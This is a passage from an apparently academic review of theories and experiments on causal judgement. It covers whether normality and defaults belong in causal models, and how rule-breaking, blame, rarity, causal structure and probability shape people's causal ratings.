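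The rule requires PN based only on how variables depend on one another, not on what is normal. This makes it the best answer so far to the original argument for defaults. But it does not change the 2005 definition's results for the staged poisoning, where the model already includes PN, or for the Queen, whose omission passes the but-for test.

The test above does not depend on whether PN is distinct from A, which one might also question because neutralising poison logically requires poison. The test needs only a situation in which the poison and the antidote are both in the cup and do not react, which is possible.

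A set of rules must also cover when to stop adding variables. Halpern proved that a verdict can keep changing as a model grows, which is a problem for anyone who relies on finding the right model. The rule about serious possibilities could exclude far-fetched additions, such as the rare fault that would stop a clock unless someone hummed, but Fischer's objection to it applies here too.

Philosophers have not yet agreed on a solution. McDonald's 2024 survey, *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, finds that each additional rule they have proposed faces concerns that keep it from being generally accepted. McDonald's *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* (2025) argues that any analysis based on causal models makes causation relative to something besides the cause and the effect. If so, removing defaults would not by itself make causation a simple relation between two events.

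### Theories that keep defaults for other reasons

In *A model-invariant theory of causation*, Gallow (2021) wants a theory whose verdicts do not change when a modeller removes an inessential variable. An earlier draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, includes default and deviant values in the causal model, alongside the variables and equations. It defines production as a relation in which a process links a cause to its effect. Production fits the clearest causal judgements, but whether it holds can depend on which variables the model includes. The draft therefore treats production as sufficient but not necessary for causation. Gallow suggests that, if the resulting theory is true, we should think of causes as transmitting deviant behaviour to their effects.

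The match fits this description, since a dropped match and a forest fire are both deviant. When the coffee is unpoisoned, the outcome is survival, which is a default, so no deviant behaviour has reached it. But survival is also the outcome when an antidote neutralises real poison, and there the antidote should count as a cause. A theory of this kind therefore needs a further provision for prevention. Andreas and Günther examine prevention in their detailed comparison with Gallow's theory in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*.

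Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, proposes a theory on which a causal claim that is true in one model remains true when variables are added. This gives a new reason for defaults. If the antidote is not a cause in the model with PN, then on this theory it cannot be a cause in the simpler model without PN. But the simpler model has the same equations as the forest fire model, where the match is a cause. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires something besides the equations, and Gallow uses defaults.

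Blanchard and Schaffer can answer that the simpler model of the coffee is a bad one, so what a theory implies about it does not matter. The disagreement is then about whether a theory of causation has to work for incomplete models. One good reason to want this is that every practical model leaves something out, and people often make causal judgements without knowing the mechanism.

Some theories that don't use counterfactuals still use deviance. *A Regularity Theory of Causation* (2024), by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, aims to explain causation through regularities and to handle cases with the same structure. It requires causes to be deviant.

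Fischer keeps defaults because they help people resolve disagreements. In a 2017 report, Frontex, the European border agency, linked rescue missions near the Libyan coast to a rise in deaths in the Central Mediterranean. It said the missions led smugglers to use less seaworthy boats and encouraged more people to attempt the crossing. The research group Forensic Oceanography disputed the claim, and Fischer reads its criticism mainly as an objection to Frontex's causal model. Fischer argues that disputants should try to agree on a model and put their normative assumptions into the defaults. They could then separate the factual question of whether rescues made crossings more dangerous from the question of whether to treat rescue at sea as normal. This is a good practical reason to record defaults, but it does not show that they are part of what causation is.

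### Separating probabilities from norms

In *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, Beckers and Vennekens (2015) accept that normality affects causal judgement but object to Halpern and Hitchcock's single ordering. They use probabilities for what usually happens and a separate set of numbers for what ought to happen.

In the model of the missing pens, the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8, so both take one with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The model also gives the professor a second number, p, to represent a norm. This number is close to 0 because professors are not supposed to take pens, and it does not affect predictions about what the professor will do.

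To reproduce Halpern and Hitchcock's test, Beckers and Vennekens replace 0.7 with p and delete every option that is less probable than what actually happened. The assistant took a pen, which had probability 0.8, so they delete the option of not taking one, which had probability 0.2. The professor's option of leaving the pens alone now has probability 1 − p, so it stays. The remaining possibilities include one where only the assistant takes a pen and there is no problem, but none where the assistant does not take one. The professor, but not the assistant, is therefore a cause of the problem.

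This lets the model predict that the professor will take a pen while still treating it as a violation, which no single ranking could do. But the deletion step has a sharp threshold. If the assistant took pens only 49% of the time, the option of not taking one would not be deleted, and the assistant would count as a cause. Beckers and Vennekens then modify the test to cover more examples.

Their approach is an improvement for anyone who already wants normality in the theory, but it does not show that the theory needs normality. It also relies on defaults in its formal language, where every variable starts out false, which they call its default value, and causal laws can only make it true.

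### What would settle the matter

An experiment could vary how common poisoning is while leaving the coffee unpoisoned. The model with PN predicts people will deny that the antidote was a cause however common poisoning becomes. Halpern's ranks predict they will call it a cause once poison is no more abnormal than an antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering predicts this change only if poison becomes typical.

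To test whether disapproval affects people's judgements about the staged poisoning, we need a version in which nobody does anything wrong. Suppose a machine tests a fish tank by releasing an antidote and then, only if the antidote is present, a toxin. The fish survive. If people say the antidote saved these fish but not the bodyguards' victim, their disapproval of the fraud probably explains the difference, as Blanchard and Schaffer would expect. If people say the antidote saved neither, the 2005 definition gives the wrong answer even with a good model and no wrongdoing, and would need either defaults or some other change.

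Researchers could test rules for apt models by having people build models from the rules without knowing others' causal verdicts. If the models still matched those verdicts, the rules would account for the verdicts as Blanchard and Schaffer claim. If the modellers first had to decide which possibilities were too abnormal to include, Fischer's objection would be correct.

None of these experiments alone could show that the influence of norms is a bias, because a bias is a mistake and people might be using the word "cause" correctly. There would be better evidence of a bias if people withdrew their judgements on reflection, or if they were answering a question about blame when asked about causes.

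## Whether wrongdoing changes causal judgement or judgement of responsibility

If people are saying who is to blame when a psychologist asks them what caused something, their answers are poor evidence about causation. Most of the relevant experiments use stories like the one about Professor Smith and the pens, in which two people do the same thing but only one breaks a rule by doing it. Participants usually pick the rule-breaker as the cause. The four main explanations of this result make different predictions about less ordinary cases.

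### The missing pens

Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, wrote the pen story to test the philosopher Julia Driver's suggestion that people might single out wrongdoers as causes only because wrongdoing is unusual. In the story, professors and assistants both typically take pens, so neither action is unusual, but the department's receptionist has repeatedly emailed reminders that only assistants are allowed to. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left.

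Participants rated how much they agreed that each person caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The mean rating was 2.2 for Smith and −1.2 for the assistant.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, repeated the study with a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, with means of 4.05 for Smith and 2.51 for the assistant. These means correspond to 0.05 and −1.49 on Knobe and Fraser's scale. On average, participants in the replication were neutral about whether Smith caused the problem, and the difference arose because they denied that the assistant did. In a version without the rule against professors taking pens, the means were 3.0 for Smith and 3.53 for the assistant. The rule raised Smith's rating by about one point and lowered the assistant's by about the same amount, although the assistant acted the same way in both versions.

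The same result appears in another story used by Sytsma and colleagues. A company's unstable computer crashes whenever two people log in at once, so the company permits logging in only from the ground floor. Lauren logs in from the ground floor at the same moment as Jane logs in from the second floor, and neither knows about the other. People with no training in philosophy are more likely to say that Jane caused the crash than that Lauren did.

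### Four explanations

Hitchcock and Knobe think people make a genuine causal judgement. On their account, when someone breaks a rule, people think about what would have happened if the person had obeyed it, and notice that the problem would not have arisen. The sampling models build on this idea. Blame has no role in Hitchcock and Knobe's account, so people should judge a malfunctioning part the same way as a professor who breaks a rule. But the account predicts that breaking a rule will affect causal judgement only if obeying it would have changed the outcome. Knobe was still defending the role of normality in causal judgement in January 2026, according to a talk abstract on The Experimental Philosophy Blog.

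The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that the wish to blame comes before the causal judgement. People react at once to someone's character, conduct and results, and if the reaction is negative enough, they exaggerate how much that person caused the outcome to justify blaming them. On this view, the concept of a cause has nothing to do with norms, and people make an error when they let a broken rule affect their causal judgement. Anything else that makes a person look bad could produce the same error. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes Alicke's 1992 study of a driver who speeds home and has a collision. Participants judged him more of a cause when he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present.

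The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann attribute the effect of wrongdoing on people's answers to the wording of the question. "Who caused the problem?" can be about how the problem came about or about who is accountable for it. If participants think it is about accountability, their answers don't reveal how they think about causes. On this explanation, a broken rule should stop affecting the answers once it is clear that the question is about the mechanism.

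Justin Sytsma agrees that participants are expressing a view about responsibility but denies that they have misunderstood anything or made a mistake. In Sytsma's view, the ordinary concept of causation is partly normative, at least when people apply it to one another. Saying that Smith caused the problem is close to saying that Smith is responsible for it. If so, only things that properly bear on responsibility should affect the judgement. Sytsma repeated Alicke's driver study and found that participants also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver. Bad driving makes someone more responsible for a collision, so the original result need not reflect a bias.

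The table shows where the four accounts come apart.

| Case | Hitchcock and Knobe | Alicke | Samland and Waldmann | Sytsma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object malfunctions | Rated more of a cause | No effect, as there is nobody to blame | No effect, as there is nobody to hold accountable | Outside the theory, which concerns people |
| Someone breaks a rule with no bearing on the outcome | No effect | Rated more of a cause | Rated more of a cause if people hold the rule-breaker accountable | No effect |
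| The question is plainly about the mechanism | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
| Someone does a risky thing habitually, not just once | Rated less of a cause | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | Rated more of a cause |

### Malfunctioning objects and outcomes still to come

Some early evidence about objects favoured explanations based on blame or accountability. When someone acts wrongly with a tool, people rate the person as more of a cause but not the tool, even though the outcome depended on both. But a tool that works properly has broken no norm, even if someone misuses it, so a fairer test is a tool that fails. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (Kominsky and Phillips, 2019) compared stories about people acting immorally and objects malfunctioning, and in both, participants tended to choose whatever had violated the norm.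 Blame is a poor explanation for this result because people don't want to punish a faulty machine.

The philosopher David Rose objects that written stories can make objects sound like agents, because many verbs suggest that their subject acts on purpose. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, used short videos instead. In each video, two balls collide and one heads towards a goal through a forked tube, which a paddle may or may not block. Before watching, participants learned that one of the events was not supposed to happen. They might read, for example, that the balls were not supposed to collide, or that the paddle was supposed to block the tube. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose from a list what "will cause the ball to reach the goal".

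In the first experiment, 275 people each watched three videos under both norms. The odds of choosing one event (the collision or the paddle) over the other were about 3 to 14 times as high when the chosen event was the one that broke the norm. In the second experiment, with 359 people and four videos, the odds were about 6 to 14 times as high.

This fits poorly with Alicke's explanation, because a ball that rolls into a goal harms nobody, and it had not yet reached the goal when participants answered. Henne and colleagues allow that a defender of Alicke could say that people expect to blame someone later. That might work for two cars heading for a crash, but it is hard to see whom anyone would expect to blame for the position of a paddle. The absence of people is probably a bigger problem than the outcome being in the future, since participants could see where the ball was going.

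The phrase "not supposed to" might still suggest a person whose wishes were violated. In a fourth experiment, with 211 people, Henne and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with videos that showed participants what usually happened. Some participants first watched five videos in which the balls never collided, while others watched five in which the balls always collided and the paddle always blocked the tube. They all then saw a video in which the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. Half of them had read that the balls were mechanical objects. The others had read that people were controlling the balls, which now had smiling faces.

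Participants who saw the faces thought the collision was more intentional, and still tended to select the abnormal event as the cause. This tendency did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.09), but the estimated difference was more than half as large as the effect of abnormality itself, so the experiment was too imprecise to show that agency makes no difference. It also tested only rare events, not forbidden ones.

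Participants also rated the paddle as more "responsible" for the goal when its failure to move was unusual, whether or not people controlled the balls. They presumably did not think the paddle was morally at fault, so "responsible" can evidently be as ambiguous as "cause". Researchers often find a close correlation between ratings of the two in stories about people, but because of this ambiguity, the correlation does not show that causal judgements are moral ones.

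These experiments are consistent with Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation. Blame and accountability cannot explain why people prefer abnormal causes in general, but they could still contribute to that preference when the abnormal event is a person's misconduct.

### Not knowing the rule

Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips found that people who break a rule without knowing it do not get higher causal ratings than people who obey it. This seems to be good evidence that causal ratings reflect blame, since ignorance is an excuse. It also raises a problem for the formal theories. If professors may not take pens, a world in which Professor Smith takes none conforms better to the policy whether or not Smith knows about it. Smith's knowledge affects Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering only if the modeller includes it.

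Kirfel and Phillips nevertheless prefer an explanation in terms of alternatives. They suggest that people do not see an ignorant person's behaviour as abnormal, and so do not imagine that person acting differently. This is possible, but the theory needs it as an extra assumption, whereas explanations based on blame or responsibility already predict the result. Güver and Kneer point out that those explanations also imply an exception, because someone who ought to have known the rule is negligent and so should still be rated more of a cause.

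### Good, bad and harmless outcomes

In the pen story, the professor breaks a rule and something bad happens, so either could be affecting people's answers. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, separated these two factors in an experiment with 2,022 people and 18 versions of one story. Alice and Zoe work for a company whose central computer does something unexpected whenever two people are logged in. In the neutral version, it sends an empty email to a nonexistent address. In the good version, it deletes spam containing viruses, and in the bad version, it deletes work emails containing important customer information. Nobody at the company knows that the computer does this.

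In half the versions, Zoe breaks a rule by logging in at 9 am. The company permits only Alice to log in during the morning and only Zoe during the afternoon, so that someone is always free to answer the phone. Of the participants, 1,283 said who had caused the effect, choosing from Alice, Zoe, both, neither and not sure. The other 739 rated how much praise or blame each woman deserved.

Both women logged in at 9 am, and the computer sent the empty email. When there was no rule, 81.5% of participants said that both women had caused this. When Zoe was breaking the rule, 80.4% said that Zoe alone had caused it and 12.0% said that both had. Making the outcome good or bad did not significantly change these answers.

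Reuter and colleagues stress that the rule was about telephones, not emails. That is true of its purpose, but if Zoe had obeyed the rule, she would not have been logged in and the computer would not have sent the email. Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation therefore predicts the result. Alicke's can explain it too, because participants blamed Zoe even when the email was harmless, giving her a mean of −2.00 on a scale from −3 (very blameworthy) to 3 (very praiseworthy). They gave Alice 1.43 for doing no more than the policy allowed, which may help explain why rule-followers like the assistant in the pen story get such low causal ratings.

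In the versions without a rule, fewer participants said that both women had caused the outcome when the computer deleted customer emails (48.6%), and more said that neither had (43.2%, up from 11.1%). Neither Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation nor Alicke's predicts this. Hitchcock and Knobe's gives no reason for a change, because nobody did anything abnormal. Alicke's implies that a worse outcome should make people keener to find a culprit, but participants were less willing to name one, and their ratings of blame stayed close to zero.

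Yet participants knew that the computer deleted the emails only because two people were logged in. Anyone who took "Who caused it?" as a question about what the deletion depended on should have answered "both". The many who answered "neither" seem to have been excusing two people who could not have foreseen any harm. We would expect this if they took the question to be about accountability, as Samland and Waldmann think, or if causing harm already implies responsibility for it, as Sytsma thinks. Reuter and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, although they did not ask about responsibility directly. The "neither" answers are also some of the best evidence that people's answers to "Who caused it?" are not purely about dependence.

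The order of events also mattered. When one woman logged in at 9 am and the other at 9.30, with no rule and a harmless email, only about 40% of participants said that both had caused it, and about 44% chose the one who logged in later. This may be because the later event raises the probability of the outcome more. Before anyone has logged in, one log-in makes an email only somewhat more likely, but once someone is logged in, another makes it certain. A broken rule outweighed this preference. When Zoe broke the rule by logging in first and Alice followed half an hour later, 62.7% said that Zoe alone was the cause and 14.7% chose Alice. Henne and colleagues found a similar preference for the later event in their videos, as well as the preference for the abnormal one. None of the four explanations accounts for the effect of order, so whichever is right about rules, something else also affects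 which cause people select.

### Rules that make no difference

Güver and Kneer went further than Reuter and colleagues by testing cases in which obeying the rule would have made no difference to the outcome. Their five preregistered experiments had 2,688 participants. In one story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody knows that the powder is combustible. Mark's cigarette ignites it, injuring several people.

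Some participants read nothing about rules. Others read that the organisers had banned smoking. In a third version, the organisers had banned going topless, and Mark was wearing only underwear. In a fourth, they had asked everyone to wear a green cap to help break a world record, and Mark had decided not to. A second story had the same design. Mark leaves bin bags outside his building, sparks from construction work set them alight, and the building catches fire. Depending on the version, the city has no relevant rule, forbids leaving things near entrances, or requires blue bags where Mark uses otherwise identical grey ones. In a fourth version, the tenants must tie their bags with a special sailor's knot because so many sailors live there.

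The next table shows how much each rule affected participants' agreement that Mark caused the injuries. Each figure is the difference between means divided by the standard deviation; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The first column of figures comes from participants who each read one version. The second comes from participants who each read about a man who broke no rule and a man who broke one, on the same page, and rated both.

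| Rule broken | One version each | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Festival: no smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Festival: no going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Festival: wear a green cap | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Bin bags: not near the entrance | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Bin bags: blue bags only | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Bin bags: sailor's knot | 0.89 | 0.13 |

People who saw only one version rated Mark as more of a cause of the injuries because he was not wearing a green cap. This is a serious difficulty for Hitchcock and Knobe, because if Mark had worn the cap, he would still have been smoking and the powder would still have caught fire. The cap and the cigarette would be separate variables in a causal model, so a missing cap is no reason to rank a world without the cigarette as more normal.

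Hitchcock and Knobe could reply that participants imagined a larger change, such as security guards turning Mark away at the gate. Güver and Kneer admit that they did not ask participants what they thought would have happened otherwise. In their last experiment, Mark's bullet hits a hiker who has tumbled into its path. The reply is plausible for one of the rules there, which bans anyone without protective gloves and glasses from shooting. Mark has neither, so he could have obeyed by not shooting. The reply is less plausible for the rules about bag colour and knots, because a blue bag would have burned just as well as a grey one, and a sailor's knot would not obviously have kept the rubbish off the street.

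The same results are a problem for Sytsma's explanation, since Sytsma has said that the rule-breaking must be connected with the outcome. The explanation could still be right if people inferred something relevant about Mark from his breaking a silly rule, as they did about the driver from the cocaine. Güver and Kneer therefore asked participants about several likely inferences. The irrelevant rules did not significantly change how strongly participants believed that Mark knew the injuries would occur or wanted them to occur.

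The most promising candidate was carelessness. In the fourth experiment, with 960 people, some participants judged how foreseeable an accident was before they learned about the fire. Whether Mark broke the rules about blue bags or knots made almost no difference to their answers (0.03 and 0.06), but breaking them raised their later ratings of him as a cause by 0.71 and 0.77. Participants who already knew about the fire did think the accident more foreseeable when Mark had broken one of these rules. That looks like hindsight bias, which cannot justify holding him more responsible.

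Something similar may happen with serious crimes. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged the person who carried out a crime to be more of a cause, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment than the person who solicited it, although criminal law does not treat either role as inherently worse. They did so even when a further act by the victim made the harm harder to foresee. One suggestion is that people who want to blame someone disregard their own view that the harm was unforeseeable. But the person who carries out a crime is also closer to the harm, and people tend to favour later causes anyway, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the green cap case.

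The side-by-side results provide the evidence of bias that the dispute about defaults lacked. When participants could see that the only difference between two men was a cap, more than 80% gave them identical causal ratings. Most people apparently do not believe, when they think about it, that such rules matter. Comparing the two men may also have shown participants what the researchers were testing and made them try to be consistent. But if that alone explained the identical ratings, it should also have removed the effect of the smoking ban, and about two thirds of participants still rated the man who broke the ban differently from the man who broke no rule.

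So Alicke's theory explains the results for irrelevant rules well, but the results for relevant rules less well. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases persist even after reflection, as when people continue to prefer an option described as saving lives over the same option described as losing them. This is possible, but it would make the theory very hard to refute. If an effect that disappears on reflection counts as a bias, then one that persists is at least some evidence that people mean what they say.

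Güver and Kneer also report that blame ratings statistically accounted for the whole effect of each kind of rule on causal ratings. This fits Alicke's theory, but it cannot show which judgement came first, because participants who thought Mark was more of a cause would have had reason to blame him more.

### What one person usually does

Sytsma and colleagues tested a distinction missing from earlier studies of the pen story, between acts that are unusual for a group and acts that are unusual for the person who does them. For example, if 90% of a university's philosophy professors almost never smoke during seminar breaks but Professor Madeup almost always does, her smoking is atypical for a professor but typical for her.

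If people judge causes by how easily they can imagine something else happening, an act should be more of a cause when it is unusual, either for the group or for the person. Sytsma and colleagues instead predicted that what other professors do would make no difference to Smith's rating, because "everybody does it" is a poor excuse. They expected a person's own habits to matter, with habitual acts rated as more of a cause than rare ones. Someone who jaywalks every day is more to blame for an accident than someone who does it once, because the habit made an accident more likely in the long run.

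A study by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby had provided some evidence against the first prediction. They changed the pen story so that assistants did not typically take pens, and expected this to raise the assistant's rating. It did not, but Smith's rating differed from the one in Knobe and Fraser's study. Sytsma and colleagues gave this difference little weight because nobody had predicted it, the two studies used students in different countries, and one had only 18 participants. Their new experiments, the first with 151 people and three versions of the story, supported both predictions.

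This result is the strongest support for Sytsma's explanation and a problem for any theory that treats rarity and wrongdoing as two forms of the same abnormality. But the pen story is not an ideal test, because a professor who habitually takes pens has presumably taken more of them, and so has done more to empty the desk, than one who took a single pen on Monday. Participants could have rated the habitual taker higher for that reason, without thinking about responsibility. The jaywalker story would be a better test, since earlier crossings do not contribute to today's accident.

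Habit also seems to work differently for objects. In Henne and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants preferred the event that the earlier videos had made unusual, just as they prefer the rarer draw in the game where a player needs both colours. This is consistent with Sytsma's theory, which covers only human agents, but it means that the word "caused" works differently for objects than for people.

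### What people take the question to mean

Samland and Waldmann's explanation is the easiest to test, because a researcher can change the question or its setting. In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* (Samland and Waldmann, 2015), participants learned how an outcome came about from a series of individual trials instead of a written summary. This put more stress on the causal mechanism, and broken rules no longer affected participants' causal judgements.

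A psychology thesis from Toulouse, however, found that an agent's bad character or conduct still had an effect when the conversational setting indicated how to interpret the causal question (Goulette 2023, *La rationalité des jugements causaux*). Goulette ran two studies with 407 people and concluded that the effect is more likely to be a bias than a result of ambiguity.

The two findings are compatible if learning from trials affects causal judgement as well as clarifying the word "caused". Someone who has watched an outcome come and go many times has direct evidence of what it depends on, and may rely less on who broke a rule. In that case Samland and Waldmann's result would show that good causal evidence weakens the effect of wrongdoing, not that people had misunderstood the question. The side-by-side ratings of the two smokers also suggest that people had not misunderstood it. Participants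 answered one question about both men, with one scale directly below the other, and it would be odd for most of them to read "caused" as a causal term for the first man and a moral one for the second. Sytsma's view explains these ratings more easily, since it gives the word the same partly moral meaning in both answers.

A wish to blame can distort causal judgement only to a limited extent. In four earlier studies with 1,081 people, Goulette varied both the agent's moral character and the strength of the causal link between the agent's actions and the harm. An unpleasant agent seemed to bias how participants looked for information only when there was some causal link. Most participants named the strongest cause as the main one, even when someone they had reason to dislike was also involved.

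## How causal structure and probability change the effect of abnormality

Breaking a rule raises a person's causal rating in the pen story, where the shortage occurred only because two people each took a pen, but lowers it when either of two acts would have been enough. These results count against the idea that people pick out wrongdoers as causes in order to blame them, because breaking a rule should then raise the rating in both cases.

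### When either act is enough

Icard and colleagues found this reversal while testing a prediction of their sampling model. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy share an office with a motion detector. In the conjunctive version, the detector goes off when more than one person is in the room. In the disjunctive version, one person is enough. Both arrive at 9 am, and the detector goes off. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but in half the versions Billy is supposed to stay away.

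This experiment used four stories about broken rules. A second experiment used four stories about unlikely events, such as a committee approving an application when it almost never does. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Billy, or the unlikely event, had caused the outcome. The table gives the mean ratings from the 426 participants in the first experiment and the 370 in the second.

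| Structure and kind of abnormality | Abnormal | Normal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, broken rule | 5.61 | 3.37 | +2.24 |
| Both needed, unlikely event | 5.58 | 4.58 | +1.00 |
| Either enough, broken rule | 3.25 | 4.18 | −0.93 |
| Either enough, unlikely event | 3.89 | 4.67 | −0.78 |

When one person was enough to set off the detector, Billy's rating fell if he broke the rule, even though his conduct was worse. If these ratings express responsibility, the fact that Suzy would have set off the detector anyway could explain why Billy's rating did not rise when he disobeyed, but it would not explain why his rating fell.

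Blame may still influence the ratings. Under Icard and colleagues' formulas, making an event less normal should lower its rating in a disjunctive structure at least as much as it raises its rating in a conjunctive one. In both experiments the rise was larger than the fall, and for broken rules it was more than twice as large. A wish to blame Billy would raise his rating in both structures, adding to the rise and reducing the fall. Icard and colleagues suspect this happens, because the rise was smaller in the one story with a good outcome. They suggest that people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

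### How one event affects the rating of another

In a conjunctive structure, an abnormal event also lowers the causal ratings of the other events that the outcome needed. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips et al., 2015) showed this in four experiments. In one story, Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time, and wins only if the coin comes up heads and the dice total is high enough. The total has to be more than 2 in one version (a probability of 35/36) and more than 11 in the other (1/36). Alex gets heads and rolls a 12 in both versions. Participants gave the coin flip less credit for the win when the total had to be more than 11, although heads was equally likely in both versions.

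Broken rules had the same effect. When the motion detector needed two people, participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there. They also rated the assistant in the pen story as less of a cause when the professor broke a rule.

Kominsky and colleagues explain this by proposing that people consider whether Suzy's arrival would still have been sufficient if things had gone differently. If Billy should not have been there, it is easy to imagine him absent, and then Suzy alone would not have set off the detector. *Causal superseding* rejects the alternative explanation that there is a fixed amount of causal responsibility to share out, so that Suzy must lose whatever Billy gains. It cites earlier studies which found that when an outcome needed several causes, people judged each of them fully responsible.

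This explanation implies that supersession should disappear when one person is enough, because Suzy would then set off the detector with or without Billy. Kominsky and colleagues found no supersession in the disjunctive version of either story. This is further evidence against the idea of a fixed amount to share out. On that idea, Suzy's rating should have risen, because Billy's falls when he breaks the rule in the disjunctive version.

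### One hundred combinations of probabilities

These experiments compared likely events with unlikely ones, but did not show how ratings change in between. Morris and colleagues therefore varied the probabilities in the game with two boxes, in which a player called Joe draws one ball from each box without looking. To win a dollar, he needs both a green ball and a blue ball in the first experiment, and either one in the second. A picture showed the proportion of green balls in the left box and of blue balls in the right. Each proportion ranged from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 100 combinations.

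Joe always drew both colours and won. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that drawing the green ball caused him to win. Each participant was asked about five randomly chosen combinations. The first experiment had 999 participants and 4,964 ratings, and the second had 1,013 participants and 5,039 ratings, so each combination received about 50 ratings in each experiment.

| Change in the boxes | Joe needs both colours | Either colour is enough |
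|---|---|---|
| Green becomes more common | Green rated lower (abnormal inflation) | Green rated higher (abnormal deflation) |
| Blue becomes more common | Green rated higher (supersession) | Green rated lower (reverse supersession) |
| Green becomes certain | Extra drop for green; blue's probability stops mattering | No extra change; blue's probability stops mattering |
| Blue becomes certain | Extra rise for green; green's probability stops mattering | Extra drop for green; green's probability stops mattering |

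Reverse supersession was surprising because earlier studies had found no supersession in disjunctive structures. Morris and colleagues advise caution because the effect was small and came mostly from the cases where blue was certain, though a tiny effect remained without them (p = 0.02). They suggest that earlier studies may have missed such a weak effect because those studies compared only two levels of probability, or that the effect may occur only in games like this one.

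The changes at certainty were much clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, a green ball that was certain received an average rating of 0.27, whereas the trend in the other conjunctive cases implied 0.41 to 0.44. When blue was certain, green received an average rating of 0.70, whereas the trend implied 0.53 to 0.55. Abnormal inflation was weak between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8.

This may partly explain why the match and the oxygen are such a persuasive example. Oxygen is practically certain to be present, not just more common than struck matches, and certainty has an especially large effect. Some psychologists hold that people treat an event that was certain to occur as an enabling condition, not a cause. But participants rated a green ball that was certain to be drawn as somewhat causal when Joe needed both colours, and highly causal when either was enough. People may instead exaggerate the difference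 between "almost certain" and "certain", as they do in choices between gambles. That could explain the sudden changes, but not why one ball's probability stops mattering when the other ball is certain to be drawn.

The averages also hide much disagreement. About 70% of the average ratings in the conjunctive game were between 4 and 6 on the original scale, but only 20% of individual ratings were. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* reports a similar pattern, with answers clustering at several points on the scale. People gave more all-or-nothing answers when they were confident and more graded ones when they were not. An average near the middle therefore does not show that most people consider an event half a cause. But differences in confidence did not explain away the effects of normality and causal structure.

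### How well the theories fit

Morris and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of several theories. Icard and colleagues' formulas fitted best overall, with a correlation of 0.73 in the conjunctive game and 0.64 in the disjunctive game. An older measure is how much the probability that Joe won would rise if we learned that he drew a green ball. It did equally well in the conjunctive game, but in the disjunctive game it implies that a rarer ball is more of a cause, which is the opposite of what the ratings showed.

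Icard and colleagues' formulas did not capture all the results either. They predict no reverse supersession in the disjunctive game. In the conjunctive game, they imply that blue's probability should matter most when green is certain, but in that case it stopped mattering.

The correlation measure that Quillien and Lucas later proposed does better in the conjunctive game. If it gives no weight to what actually happened, a green ball's causal strength falls to 0 as green becomes certain, for any probability of blue below 1. The fall is steepest at the end. If half the balls in the right box are blue, green's strength drops from 0.41 to 0.30 as its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and then to 0 as it reaches 1. In the disjunctive game, however, if either ball is certain, so is winning, and the correlation is undefined because the outcome never varies. Participants still gave green an average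 rating of 0.64 when blue was certain.

### Two sufficient causes share a witness

Halpern and Hitchcock's theory does worse in the disjunctive game. It grades causes by how normal their best witnesses are. The two draws have the same witness world, in which Joe draws neither colour, just as the lightning and the match share a witness world in the disjunctive forest fire. The theory must therefore grade the two draws equally.

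Suppose that 10% of the balls in the left box are green and 80% of those in the right box are blue. People rate the blue draw as more of a cause. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines, the actual world and the witness, in which neither colour is drawn, are incomparable because the witness is more typical for the left box but less typical for the right, so neither draw is a cause. If total probabilities are compared instead, both draws are causes to the same degree, because drawing neither colour (0.18) is more probable than drawing both (0.08). No other ordering could separate the two draws, because they share the same witness.

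Morris and colleagues caution that the original theory only ranks causes, and that they tested their own numerical version of it. Their version assumes that normality follows probability and gives the predicted grades values of 0, ½ and 1. Its low correlations are therefore weak evidence against the original theory. But the problem of the shared witness does not depend on those numbers, so it also applies to the original.

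The fault lies in the rule for grading causes rather than in the use of an ordering. A theory could also compare the worlds in which each event produces the outcome by itself. For the green ball, this is a world with green and no blue, which is unusual in both respects, and for the blue ball it is a world with blue and no green, which is what normally happens. Blue would then be the greater cause, as people judge. In the conjunctive game neither ball wins by itself, so comparing the witnesses would still make the rarer ball the greater cause. An ordering could capture the directions of inflation and deflation in this way, but not the sudden changes at certainty, which are differences of size.

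### When the middle probability wins

The results so far might suggest that people prefer the rarer event as the cause if the outcome needs both events, and the more common one if either is enough. Konuk and colleagues used a game that this rule does not cover, in which a player draws a ball from each of three urns and wins by drawing at least two coloured balls. The probability of drawing a coloured ball is 0.05 in one urn, 0.5 in another and 0.95 in the third. Participants saw a player called John draw a coloured ball from all three urns, then rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that he won because of each ball.

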